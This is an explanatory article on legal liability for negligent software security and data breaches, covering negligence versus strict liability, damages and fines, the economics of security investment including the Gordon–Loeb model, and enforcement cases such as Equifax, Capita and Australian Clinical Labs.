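# Civil and Criminal Liability for Negligent Software Security

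## What does liability for negligent software security mean?

Liability for negligent software security is a company's legal responsibility for harm caused by taking too little care over the software it writes or the data it stores. The harm is usually a data breach (or data leak), in which personal or confidential data reaches people who have no right to it, through an attack or by accident. Supporters of heavier liability want companies to face large damages or fines after such leaks, and some also want prosecutors to charge executives. They expect firms to spend more on security in response. Industry representatives interviewed for The Record's *The struggle for software liability* expect firms to spend time on compliance instead, and to innovate less.

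The proposal covers two kinds of company. Data holders, such as hospitals, banks and shops, store the data that leaks. Software vendors make the software that data holders run. Their legal positions differ considerably, and writers on the subject tend to write about only one. In *Design questions in the software liability debate*, Hamin, Brackett and colleagues (2024) surveyed 123 pieces of writing on vendors for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and left data holders out as a separate topic.

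### Who could have stopped the leak, and who pays for it

Suppose a clinic with 40,000 patients sends test results to laboratories through a file-transfer program licensed from a vendor. Because of a flaw in the program, anyone who types a certain string into the login page can get in without a password. In January a researcher tells the vendor about the flaw. In April the vendor releases a patch, a small update that fixes it. The clinic's only technician has other work and does not install the patch. In June an attacker finds the clinic's server, gets in and copies every record.

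The vendor could have prevented this by testing the login page before it sold the program. After the sale, a faster patch would have shortened the period of danger but would not have protected this clinic, which ignored the patch for two months. The clinic could have installed the patch, deleted records it no longer needed, or limited which computers could reach the server. The patients could not have protected themselves, because they did not choose the program and had probably never heard of it.

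The attacker is the most to blame and the hardest to reach. According to the US National Research Council's *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002), serious attackers break into easier targets first and launch the main attack from there, which makes them hard to trace. A patient who wants compensation will therefore look to the clinic or the vendor. Some leaks involve no attacker. In November 2007, the British public learned that the tax authority had lost two computer disks in transit that held personal data on about 25 million people.

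The party that could have prevented an attack may not be the one that bears its cost. A cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it is called an externality. In *Information Security and Externalities*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier listed the parties to a typical attack as the vendor, the writer of the attack tool, the attacker and the owner of the network, and complained that the owner bears the whole cost. That is roughly right for an attack that merely shuts a network down, but in a data leak the people whose records are exposed also bear costs, and his list omits them. In its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), the Biden administration complained that careless data holders "externalize the costs onto everyday Americans" in this way.

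In the invented case, the clinic pays for investigators, repairs and letters to patients. Hamin and colleagues cite a US government review of several studies, in which the median cost of an incident ranged from $50,000 to $250,000 and the mean from $400,000 to $7 million, so a few very expensive incidents must pull the average up. The patients suffer any fraud that follows, and some have to live with strangers knowing their diagnoses. The vendor pays for writing the patch and perhaps loses a few sales. It probably owes the clinic nothing, because virtually all software licences contain clauses that protect the vendor from liability.

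So the clinic is the vendor's victim, but its patients may also hold it partly responsible. Courts are used to dividing blame. Schneier's *Information Security and Liabilities* (2008) compares the situation to a car crash, where a judge may hold the driver, the carmaker and others each partly responsible. Patches make this harder for software. If the vendor's responsibility ends on the day it releases a patch, vendors can ship careless code and then issue a stream of updates, which small organisations struggle to install. But if it never ends, vendors pay for the neglect of customers who ignored a free repair. Of the 123 pieces that Hamin and colleagues read, only 40 mentioned the user's conduct; nine endorsed taking it into account and two objected.

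### Damages, fines and criminal penalties

Private damages are money that a court orders one party to pay another. Compensatory damages match the loss, and punitive damages are a further sum added as punishment. In most lawsuits of this kind the victim has to prove a loss, which many people affected by a leak cannot do. Suppose 200 of the clinic's patients can show that fraudsters took $1,000 from each of them because of the leak. Compensatory damages come to $200,000, and the other 39,800 patients get nothing.

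Statutory damages remove that obstacle because the legislature sets a sum per victim that the company owes without proof of actual loss. At a hypothetical $100 per victim, the clinic would owe $4 million for the same leak, twenty times as much as before, even though neither its carelessness nor the harm has changed.

Fines go to the state, and a regulator usually imposes them. Breaking the security rules can be enough for a fine even if no one has been harmed, although Hamin and colleagues note that in practice enforcement often follows news of a breach. Legislators set the maximum fine in different ways. Hamin and colleagues give a maximum of $50,120 per violation under the US law on children's online privacy. The total then depends heavily on how the regulator counts violations. Under such a rule, the clinic could owe at most $50,120 if its unpatched server counts as one violation, but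 up to about $2 billion if each exposed patient does. A turnover-based fine avoids this problem by tying the maximum to the firm's annual sales. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products containing software, the maximum is €15 million or 2.5 percent of the previous year's total sales, whichever is greater.

Criminal penalties require a prosecutor and a criminal court. A court can fine a company but can imprison only people, so executives face a threat that the company does not. A single law can include both civil and criminal penalties. Under HIPAA, the US law on the security of health data, the health department pursues civil penalties and the Department of Justice brings criminal cases.

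A reformer's choice among these depends on the goal. Of the pieces that Hamin and colleagues surveyed, 56 endorsed compensating victims and 41 wanted to change how vendors behave, with 25 endorsing both. If the goal is compensation, it matters a great deal who receives the money. A company's behaviour depends instead on how much it expects to lose, so a fine that never reaches a patient may change it as well as damages that do.

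### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable party would have taken. A party that took such care is not liable for negligence, even if harm occurs. The standard of care is the level of precaution that a court or a law treats as reasonable. A contributor to USENIX, a computing association, explained that the standard for software depends heavily on the industry's usual practice, though a court may find that practice unreasonable.

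Under strict liability, the vendor or data holder has to pay for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Suppose the attacker in the clinic example had found the flaw before anyone reported it. This would be a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has released a fix. If the vendor had tested its program thoroughly and the clinic had run its systems well, the patients would recover nothing from either under negligence, but the vendor would have to pay if it were strictly liable.

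The second outcome is plainly better for the patients, and Hamin and colleagues found that writers who cared most about compensation leaned towards strict liability. The argument against strict liability is that nobody knows how to write large programs without flaws, so it would hold good vendors liable along with bad ones. Scholars have debated this for decades without settling it. Of the 86 pieces in the sample that discussed both negligence and product liability, the branch of law where strict liability usually appears, seven endorsed both.

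Some proposals try to make liability for negligence more predictable by adding a safe harbour, which protects a firm from some or all liability if it has met stated security requirements. Legislators can also list practices so bad that a court will presume negligence when it finds them. If a company has neither met the safe harbour requirements nor used any of the listed bad practices, the court has to judge whether it was negligent.

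### Failing to secure data, and hiding the leak

Hiding a leak is a separate wrong from failing to prevent one, and a company can commit either without the other. If the clinic never installs the patch but writes to all its patients the day after it discovers the theft, it has been careless but has hidden nothing. If it does everything right, loses the records to a zero-day and then tells nobody, it may owe nothing for the leak and still have broken the law by staying silent. Concealment is a more natural subject for criminal law because it takes a decision by someone who knows what happened, while a company can fail to install a patch through mere inattention.

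The National Research Council pointed out that organisations prefer to conceal cyberattacks because publicity undermines confidence and makes managers look bad, and that a cyberattack, unlike a plane crash, need not leave publicly visible evidence. The usual legal answer is a breach notification law, which obliges a company to tell the people affected. California adopted one early, and 34 other US states had followed by August 2007. These laws work only if companies obey them, and the Council noted that people report problems more readily when they are not afraid of the consequences. Heavier penalties for the leak itself could therefore discourage companies from reporting it.

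### The idea from the early 2000s to 2023

Academic writing on liability for negligent software security goes back at least to 1967, the date of the earliest article in Hamin and colleagues' sample. Such liability became a policy proposal much later. In 2002 the National Research Council, repeating a suggestion from its 1991 report, advised legislators to consider increasing the liability of both vendors and computer system operators for breaches. Others hoped that courts would impose liability without new legislation. In *Cybersecurity Finger-pointing* (2009), Crews, a critic of the idea, quoted a speaker at a security summit in 2000 who thought companies needed "a major lawsuit" over leaks of credit card and hospital records. Around 2002, legal experts predicted in eWeek's *Software Liability Gaining Attention* that consumers would bring lawsuits on the scale of those against tobacco companies.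 Vendors had not faced litigation on that scale by 2023.

The first serious parliamentary endorsement of vendor liability came in Britain in August 2007, when the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, reporting on the security of ordinary internet users, recommended that the government explore it at European level. Richard Clayton, the committee's specialist adviser, wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper (2007), a Cambridge security blog, that almost every witness except Schneier had argued against the proposal, and he attributed much of the opposition to self-interest. He supported the proposal but thought it might take "a decade or two" of court cases before vendors knew where they stood. His slides for the University of Cambridge (2008) show that the committee had in mind liability first where someone could demonstrate negligence, and a comprehensive regime in the longer term. At the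 first stage, the clinic's claim would depend on how the faulty login page had got through the vendor's testing.

In the UK Government's *The Government Reply to the Fifth Report from the House of Lords* (2007), ministers saw "scope for further discussion" of liability for negligent software security during a European review of consumer law. When the Lords asked for an update, a minister told them that the review was unlikely to take the subject up, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Personal Internet Security* (2008). The committee agreed that Britain should not act alone and pressed the government to say what it would do instead.

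In the United States the idea reached official policy through national security. Congress had asked the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of legislators and outside experts, for a strategy against major cyberattacks. The commission's *Executive Summary* (2020) called on Congress, in recommendation 4.2, to make "final goods assemblers" of software, hardware and firmware liable for damage from attacks on "known and unpatched vulnerabilities" for as long as they support the product. The final goods assembler is the firm that puts the finished product together, whoever wrote the parts. This was much narrower than what the Lords had wanted. The clinic's vendor would be liable for an attack between January and April, when it knew of the flaw and had released no fix, but probably not for the attack in June. Jim Dempsey of Stanford University objected in his interview with The Record that vendors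 should also be liable for undiscovered flaws that reasonable coding would have avoided.

The White House went further in its March 2023 strategy. It undertook to work with Congress on a law that would hold vendors liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions, and that would stop those with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. It promised a safe harbour for companies that develop and maintain their software securely, and it wanted to exempt open-source developers, who publish code for anyone to use, from liability when someone else builds that code into a commercial product. It also backed national requirements for data holders to secure personal data. Schneier (2023), in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy*, welcomed the shift towards vendors, which he had been urging since at least 2003, but added that the hard parts are always in the implementation. The strategy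 would not bind anyone until Congress legislated. In September 2024 CSC 2.0 (2024), the project that carries on the Solarium Commission's work, still called the White House's effort to design a liability framework "nascent".

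## How is liability supposed to raise spending on security?

The proposals made between 2002 and 2023 all assumed that firms will spend more on security once they have to pay for harm that now falls on other people. This reasoning comes from the economics of accidents.

Suppose a company holds 1 million customer records, and a leak would cause $50 of harm per record, or $50 million in total. The chance of a leak is 4 percent a year. A security programme costing $600,000 a year would cut that chance to 2 percent, preventing an average of 2 percent of $50 million, or $1 million, of harm a year. That is more than the programme costs, so it is worth buying.

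Now suppose that the firm bears only 10 percent of the harm, and its customers and their banks bear the rest. The programme then saves the firm $100,000 a year and costs it $600,000, so a profit-seeking firm will not buy it. The firm would break even if it bore 60 percent of the harm, since 60 percent of the $1 million in harm that the programme prevents is $600,000. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the US Council of Economic Advisers called this "rational underinvestment". Liability is meant to raise the firm's share of the harm until the programme pays for itself.

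### How much care is worth taking

Courts make a version of the same comparison using the Hand test, named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under this test, a precaution is due when it costs less than the probability of harm times the size of the harm. Miller (2024) states the test more carefully in *Navigating Data Security Challenges*, a Mercatus Center paper, comparing the cost of the extra precaution with the *reduction* in expected loss that it would bring. The distinction matters because few precautions remove a risk entirely. In the invented case, probability times harm is $2 million, but the programme removes only half the risk, so its cost should be compared with $1 million.

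The economist Steven Shavell turned this into a general rule for how much care to take. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) defines the efficient level of care as the one that minimizes the cost of care plus expected harm, x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss if one happens. Shavell assumes that each extra dollar of care lowers the probability by less than the dollar before it, so the sum is smallest where p′(x)L = −1, which means that the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

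Suppose the data holder could also buy round-the-clock monitoring for another $500,000 a year, which would lower the chance of a leak from 2 percent to 1.4 percent.

| Yearly spending | Chance of a leak | Expected harm | Spending plus all harm | Spending plus 10% of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | $2.0M | $2.0M | $0.20M |
| $600,000 programme | 2% | $1.0M | $1.6M | $0.70M |
| Programme and monitoring, $1.1M | 1.4% | $0.7M | $1.8M | $1.17M |

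The programme without monitoring is the best choice when everyone's losses are counted, because monitoring costs $500,000 and prevents only $300,000 of harm. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm does best for itself by spending nothing. Even a firm that makes the best overall choice has a 2 percent chance of a leak each year, or about one leak every fifty years, so a leak alone does not prove negligence.

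The $50 a record is the least certain figure here. If a court counted only fraud losses, and these came to $10 a record, the programme would prevent $200,000 of harm a year, and a firm bearing all of that harm would be right not to buy it. Kesan and Hayes (2019), in *Liability for Data Injuries*, argue that economic loss is a poor measure of the harm because exposure also injures people's privacy and autonomy. They may well be right, but a court would then have no obvious figure for L, on which the efficient level of care depends.

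### Why customers do not fix the problem themselves

If customers could see which firms were careful, they would pay those firms more, and firms would have a reason to buy the programme without any law. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022), a Bank of Canada working paper, models what happens when customers cannot see this. The attacker first picks a type of attack, which may hurt mainly the firm (ransomware that halts its operations) or mainly its customers (theft of their assets). Firms then choose how much to spend on security and what fee to charge, customers choose a firm, and the attacker chooses how hard to attack each firm.

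Firms compete on security spending when clients can observe it. When clients cannot, a firm gains nothing by protecting them because it has no way to convince them that it has done so. The attacker anticipates this and targets the clients. Security ratings from companies such as BitSight and UpGuard help only in part. To discourage firms from buying ratings, the attacker shifts enough of the damage onto the firms themselves that they invest in their own defence. Security improves but stays below the level that well-informed clients would have paid for.

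In the model, the remaining gap closes if a regulator sets a minimum level of security spending or the law makes firms bear all of their clients' losses from attacks. The regulator has to know the right level of spending for each kind of firm. Under liability, the firm works out that level itself, but a court has to be able to measure the losses. This result is theoretical and concerns clients, who at least chose the firm.

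Some of the harm spreads to the wider economy. Baksy and Caratelli (2026), in *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*, built a model of the US economy in which productivity falls for everyone as the share of firms under attack rises. The subsidy that maximises total output would lead firms to invest almost 11 percent more in security on average. That gap is fairly modest, but the spillover in the model is lost output and does not include what people suffer when strangers read their records. Lawsuits by the people in a leaked file would not make the firm pay for that lost output.

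### Does the market already punish careless firms?

Industry leaders told The Record that liability is unnecessary because vendors already answer to their customers, and invest in security to avoid losing money and reputation. Customers who want more security can negotiate for it in their contracts. Data holders can make a similar argument. Miller notes that a firm with lax security risks a fall in its share price, and that its chief executive can lose their job after a serious breach. Ahnert and colleagues cite Kamiya and co-authors, who found that shareholders lose more after a successful attack than the firm pays out of pocket. If a leak drove away enough customers to cost the invented data holder $30 million, the programme would pay for itself even without liability.

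Contracts can also raise spending on security. The payment-card brands require everyone who handles card data to meet a security standard with more than 200 requirements. If a shop does not comply, the brands fine the bank that processes its payments, and the bank passes the fine on to the shop. When thieves steal card data from shops, the banks that issued the cards bear most of the cost. The card industry therefore had both a reason to write these contracts and the power to enforce them, whereas no one with comparable power loses money when a clinic leaks diagnoses.

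Miller replies to the market argument in roughly the same way. Reputation works poorly as an incentive when most of the people harmed are not the firm's customers, as with data brokers and credit-reporting agencies. Equifax, an American credit-reporting agency, disclosed in 2017 that thieves had taken records on 143 million Americans. Its customers include the lenders who buy credit reports. The people described in the reports could not take their business elsewhere, because they were not its customers. Even when the victims are customers, many cannot compare firms' security, so a careless firm may lose nothing until it has a breach.

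Fisk (2002), in *Causes & Remedies for Social Acceptance of Network Insecurity*, argued that customers had learned to tolerate faulty software, so vendors could succeed without improving it. He compared this to the car industry before foreign competition and government safety rules. In 2024, experts who spoke to The Record still thought few customers had any leverage over the software giants or knew enough about security to make demands. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council cited certain makers of VPNs, programs that give staff a private connection to their office network, as proof that the market does not punish negligent vendors.

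The replies are convincing for Equifax and for ordinary people buying software. They are weaker for a company that sells to a few large banks, each with its own security staff and lawyers. The two sides disagree about how much of the example's $50 million the firm already bears, and that share differs between firms.

### What strict liability and negligence each do to the sums

Under strict liability with full compensation, the firm pays $50 million whenever its records leak. Its own costs are then those in the fourth column of the table, so it buys the $600,000 programme, which now has the lowest total cost for the firm as well.

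Negligence gives a firm a stronger incentive to adopt the programme than strict liability does. A firm with the programme has met the standard of care and owes nothing for a leak, while a firm without it expects to pay 4 percent of $50 million, or $2 million a year. The programme therefore saves the firm $2 million under negligence, but only $1 million under strict liability, where it would still pay for the leaks that happen anyway. Shavell describes the incentive under negligence as sharper for this reason.

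The difference matters most when damages fall short of the harm. If courts award only $20 million for the leak, the programme saves the firm $400,000 a year under strict liability, which is less than its $600,000 cost. Under negligence it saves $800,000, so the firm buys it. The break-even award falls from 60 percent of the harm under strict liability to 30 percent under negligence. This assumes that the court sets the standard exactly at the $600,000 programme, which is hard to do. Miller thinks negligence is so difficult to determine that legislators should consider strict liability for leaks of consumer data.

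Unlike negligence, strict liability also gives a firm a reason to limit how much data it holds. Suppose half of the 1 million records belong to former customers, and the firm keeps them because advertising to these people earns it $200,000 a year. Even with the programme in place, those records add $500,000 a year of expected harm. A strictly liable firm would delete them, but a firm liable only for negligence would keep them because it owes nothing once it has the programme. Shavell argues more generally that people engage in risky activities too much under negligence, because they do not pay for the accidents that still happen when they take due care. A court or regulator can reduce this difference between the rules by treating needless storage as careless in itself. The US Federal Trade Commission did this when its complaint against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club listed keeping data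 longer than necessary among the company's failings.

### When some firms get away with it

A firm pays only if somebody discovers the leak, traces it to the firm and wins in court. Suppose this happens after half of all leaks, and liability is strict. A $50 million award then costs the firm an average of $25 million per leak. The programme saves the firm only $500,000 a year, so the firm will not buy it. If the court doubles the award to $100 million, the average cost returns to $50 million and the saving to $1 million. In general, the court restores the incentive by multiplying the harm by 1/q, where q is the chance that a firm that causes harm pays for it.

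In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that, for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct instead. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, a reckless firm that was certain to be caught would owe no punitive damages, while a mildly careless firm that usually escapes liability might have to pay several times the harm.

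The chance of escaping liability may be large. Miller reports that only 4 to 6 percent of publicly reported breaches have led to class actions. If q were that low, the damages would be multiplied by between 17 and 25, and the invented data holder would owe roughly $830 million to $1.25 billion, which many firms of that size could not pay. This calculation is too crude, because lawyers go after the largest and most publicised breaches, so the chance of a lawsuit over a million records is surely higher than the average. Nobody can say how much higher, or count the leaks that were never discovered.

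Courts may not need to know how many leaks escape liability. According to *Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, the multiplier is almost never necessary, because other remedies can deter equally well and are often much smaller, sometimes smaller than the harm itself. For example, if half of leaks escape and ordinary damages are $50 million, the data holder without the programme expects to pay $1 million a year under the negligence rule. Spending $600,000 on the programme removes that liability, so the data holder buys it even if courts don't double the damages. The multiplier is much more important under strict liability, or where firms expect courts to misjudge who was careful.

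### The Gordon–Loeb model and the 37 percent rule

So far the firm has had three options. Real firms can spend any amount, and the best-known account of how they should choose comes from the accounting scholars Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, write v for the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and S(z, v) for the probability that it succeeds after the firm has spent z. L is the firm's loss from a breach, already multiplied by the chance that an attack comes at all. The firm chooses z to maximise

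[v − S(z, v)]L − z,

the reduction in its expected loss minus the money it spends. This is Shavell's problem again, since whatever maximises this expression also minimises z + S(z, v)L.

Gordon and Loeb assume that a perfectly safe data set stays safe, that spending nothing leaves the risk unchanged, and that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the last, so that spending can bring it close to zero but cannot eliminate it. They consider two families of curves for the remaining risk that fit these assumptions, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz+1), where v is the initial vulnerability, z is the added spending, and α and β measure how productive that spending is. For both, the best amount to spend is always below 1/e, or about 37 percent, of vL, the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing more.

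The 37 percent figure is a ceiling, and it falls to 25 percent for the simplest curves in the first family (β = 1). It is also a share of the firm's own loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, includes harm to outsiders when calculating the best level of spending for society. For the data holder, society's expected loss is $2 million a year and the ceiling is about $736,000. If the firm bears a tenth of the harm, its own ceiling is about $74,000. A firm can therefore follow the 37 percent rule and still spend far less than is best for society.

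Gordon and Loeb prove that a firm's best level of security spending rises with L, its loss from a breach, so a law that increases that loss will increase its spending, but only once the loss passes a threshold. Suppose the chance of a leak is 4 percent divided by (1 + z/600,000), so that spending $600,000 halves it, as before. A firm that bears all the harm does best by spending about $495,000 a year, and a firm that bears 60 percent by spending about $249,000. A firm that bears 30 percent or less does best by spending nothing. In this example, a law that raised the firm's share of the harm from 10 percent to 25 percent would cost it money without changing its spending on security.

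With the other family of curves, the best level of spending rises with vulnerability and then falls, because very vulnerable data costs too much to protect. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, investing is worthwhile only when vulnerability is between about 10 and 70 percent.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 percent limit holds for every curve that fits their assumptions, and it does not. Kjell Hausken found the earliest counterexamples, but he changed the assumptions considerably, for instance by letting returns rise at first. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, kept all the original assumptions and found curves on which the best spending comes arbitrarily close to 50 percent of the expected loss. On these curves, a large enough sum removes the risk almost completely. If spending $2 million a year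 would end the data holder's risk, and the remaining risk were proportional to the square of the part of that sum not yet spent, a firm with an expected loss of $2 million should spend about $1 million. When Willemson dropped a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, the figure could approach 100 percent. Other mathematicians have proved that the 37 percent limit holds for a wide class of curves, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* accepts that it fails outside that class. Willemson's more damaging remark is that there is no reason to think any of these curves describes a real firm.

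The model also leaves out attackers who move to easier targets, precautions with a large fixed cost, and catastrophic losses. Gordon and Loeb admit there is no simple way to find the probabilities. Kesan and Hayes think common biases in human judgement lead firms to underestimate cyber risk. If the data holder believes its yearly chance of a leak is 1 percent and that the programme would halve it, the programme appears to save only $250,000 a year, even if the firm must pay for all the harm. A clear standard of care is a better remedy for that mistake than higher damages, because the firm can buy what the standard requires without estimating the risk correctly.

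### When damages are too high

Suppose strict liability applies, every leak is discovered, and the law makes the firm pay $100 million for a leak. Damages would reach that level under a multiplier meant for firms that usually escape liability, or under statutory damages of $100 a record. The monitoring service now saves the firm 0.6 percent of $100 million, or $600,000 a year, so the firm buys it for $500,000. But the service still prevents only $300,000 of harm. The other $200,000 is waste, and customers will probably pay some of it through higher prices. The firm overspends in this way once a leak costs it more than about $83 million. That figure includes lost business, so a firm that loses $40 million in business and pays $50 million in damages would overspend too.

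Excessive damages can also end useful activities. If the data holder's service earns $2 million a year before the costs of security and leaks, it is worth running, because those costs come to $1.6 million with the programme. If damages are $100 million a leak, the firm's lowest possible cost is $2.5 million, and it closes the service. Kesan and Hayes cite a warning from researchers on data breach lawsuits that heavy-handed litigation may harm innovation in unintended ways, while weak litigation fails to deter negligent firms.

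A negligence rule limits both dangers as long as firms know what the standard is. A firm that has met the standard owes nothing, whether the damages would have been $50 million or $500 million, so it has no reason to buy the monitoring. But if firms cannot tell what a court will demand, they will buy extra precautions to guard against a mistaken verdict, and more of them as damages rise. Fisk worried about unlimited claims in 2002. He suggested that large claims might be useful if security improved in proportion to them, and that legislators should perhaps cap them if it did not.

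## What does a company pay today when it leaks personal data?

The data holder in the invented example caused $50 of harm for each leaked record, but real data holders usually pay far less. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million after one of the largest leaks in American history, which exposed the data of about 147 million people. That minimum is about $3.91 per person.

An American company that leaks personal data pays for the investigation, the repairs, and the letters to victims that all fifty states now require. Miller likens the cost of these letters to a fine under strict liability, because even a careful company pays it. The rest of the cost depends on whether victims can sue and how much regulators can fine the company, which vary greatly between countries.

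### Why many American victims cannot sue

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to secure personal data. Separate federal laws cover banks, health care and education. Victims of breaches at other companies rely mostly on state law and usually sue for negligence. In federal court, they must first show standing, which means a concrete injury that the company caused and the court can remedy.

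Miller lists three injuries that a leak can cause: money lost to fraud, a higher risk of future fraud, and the burden of closing or monitoring accounts. Judges readily accept actual fraud as an injury but disagree about the other two. Federal appeals courts in some regions have let victims sue over the risk of future fraud alone, while others have held that a leak by itself does not prove injury.

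The Supreme Court has never decided a data breach case, but its ruling in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made claims based on the risk of future harm harder to bring. TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency, had wrongly flagged people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and a class of 8,185 people sued. The Court ruled five to four that only the 1,853 people whose false alerts TransUnion had sent to other businesses could claim damages. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it. The Court held that a risk of future harm does not by itself give a person standing to claim damages.

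Leak victims do not clearly belong to either group, because a stranger has seen their records but may never use them. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), a federal appeals court in New York allowed a former employee to sue after hackers obtained her Social Security number. It reasoned that the exposure resembled the publication of private facts, a wrong that courts have long recognised. Other courts want evidence that someone has misused the data. The Supreme Court's rule binds only federal courts, so some victims can sue in state courts instead.

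A victim with standing can still lose. Many judges dismiss cases because the victim has not suffered the kind of loss that negligence law compensates. Many states also apply the economic loss doctrine, which bars certain negligence claims for purely financial losses. Courts can apply it to customers, on the theory that they could have negotiated over the risk in their contracts, and to strangers, because companies might otherwise face unlimited claims from people they never dealt with. Critics reply that customers do not negotiate data protection terms with a multinational company but accept whatever it has written.

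### Class settlements and the Equifax case

Few victims lose enough to justify a lawsuit of their own, so lawyers bring class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. The company typically settles by paying into a fund. If the judge approves the settlement, victims can claim money from the fund, the lawyers collect a fee, and anyone who has not opted out loses the right to sue separately.

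In a case against the retailer Neiman Marcus, an appeals court accepted the risk of identity theft as an injury, but a judge later threw out the settlement because class members would have received different amounts. After thieves took payment card data on more than 40 million Target customers in 2013, Target agreed to a victims' fund of up to $10 million, or at most 25 cents a customer. The banks that issued the cards made their own claims.

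The Equifax settlement of July 2019 was much larger. It resolved claims by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), 48 states and the victims' lawyers. Equifax put $300 million into a fund for victims and promised up to $125 million more if the money ran out. It also paid $175 million to the states and a $100 million penalty to the CFPB. The total was between $575 million and $700 million, or $3.91 to $4.76 a person. The victims' fund started at $2.04 a person.

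Victims could claim up to $20,000 for documented losses. People who already had credit monitoring, a service that warns them of new loans in their name, could ask for cash instead, advertised as up to $125. But the settlement set aside only $31 million for these payments, enough to give 248,000 people $125 each. So many people applied that the FTC soon urged people who hadn't yet applied to choose monitoring.

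Equifax's $575 million settlement was about a sixth of its annual sales and roughly its whole profit for 2017. The company also had to spend at least $1 billion on security over five years, though it would surely have spent some of that anyway. The settlement was a serious penalty for the company, but it came to about $4 for each person whose data leaked.

The FTC itself collected no fine. It polices careless security under a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and the law does not let it fine a company for a first violation. It usually obtains an order instead, and can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 because it had broken an earlier privacy order. The FTC also used to win money for victims directly under another provision, until the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the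 provision did not allow this. Miller wants Congress to give the FTC that power.

### California's fixed sum per person

Since January 2020, California has let victims claim statutory damages. These were originally $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, and a 2025 inflation adjustment raised the range to $107 to $799. Victims can claim their actual loss instead if it is higher.

Victims can bring the claim only if someone stole or disclosed certain kinds of unencrypted sensitive data because the company failed to maintain reasonable security. Before suing for the fixed sum, they must give the company 30 days to fix the violation, but improving security after the leak does not count as a fix. The judge sets the amount within the range based on factors including the seriousness of the misconduct and the company's wealth.

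About 15 million victims of the Equifax breach lived in California. If California's privacy law had been in force in 2017, the minimum damages for them alone would have been $1.5 billion, more than double what Equifax paid for the whole country. The maximum under the law's original range would have been $11.25 billion, more than three years of Equifax's sales.

Companies have so far settled for much less than these totals. After a 2021 breach, the mobile carrier T-Mobile agreed to pay $350 million for about 76 million people, or about $4.60 each. Class members without documented losses could claim $25, and Californians $100. The law made a Californian's claim worth more, but only those who applied were paid. Plaintiffs must also still establish standing when the law sets a fixed sum, since the people who lost in *TransUnion* were claiming statutory damages too.

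### Europe and Britain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of current technology and cost. This is close to a negligence standard. The maximum fine for breaching the specific security duty is €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. Regulators can also treat poor security as a breach of the GDPR's basic principles, which raises the maximum to €20 million or 4 percent. After leaving the EU, Britain kept the percentages and set the fixed amounts at £8.7 million and £17.5 million.

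In October 2025 the UK Information Commissioner's Office fined Capita, an outsourcing company that runs pension schemes, £14 million over a 2023 cyberattack that exposed 6.6 million people's data. Capita's systems raised an alarm within ten minutes of the intrusion, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, when its target was one hour. The regulator had first proposed £45 million but settled for less after Capita improved its security and agreed not to appeal.

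France's regulator fined the telecoms companies Free Mobile and Free a combined €42 million in January 2026. An attacker had accessed data on 24 million customer contracts, including bank account numbers. The regulator criticised weak checks on staff who connected remotely and poor detection of unusual activity.

European victims face a lower barrier to claiming compensation than Americans. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a leak from Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed the data of about 6 million people. One of them wanted about €510 because she feared that someone would misuse her data. The court held that such fear can count as damage if it is well founded. It also held that a leak does not prove poor security, but the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate.

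Germany's highest civil court went further in November 2024, holding that losing control of one's data is itself damage. It suggested that about €100 might be suitable compensation in that case, which concerned a leak from Facebook. The leak covered about 6 million people in Germany. If each of them won €100, Facebook's owner, Meta, would owe €600 million, more than twice the €265 million that Ireland's regulator had fined it over the same leak. But few people will go to court for €100 unless someone organises a collective claim.

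### Australia

In December 2022 Australia raised the maximum penalty for a serious interference with privacy to A$50 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is greater. If a court cannot work out the benefit, the maximum is the greater of A$50 million and 30 percent of the company's adjusted sales over the period of the breach, or over twelve months if the breach was shorter.

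In 2025, a court ordered Australian Clinical Labs, which runs medical laboratories, to pay A$5.8 million for a 2022 leak that affected more than 223,000 people. This was the first penalty under Australia's Privacy Act, and it was set under the older rules. According to the privacy regulator's release, *Australian Clinical Labs ordered to pay penalties*, A$4.2 million was for poor security and the rest was for being slow to assess and report the leak. The judge found that the company had not managed the risk carefully enough, but reduced the penalty because it had admitted liability, cooperated, apologised and begun to improve its security.

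The old maximum was A$2.22 million per contravention, and the court counted one contravention for each person, so the theoretical maximum for the security failures alone was about A$495 billion. The judge imposed about A$19 per contravention. The company and the regulator had made joint submissions on the penalty, so both sides could accept the amount.

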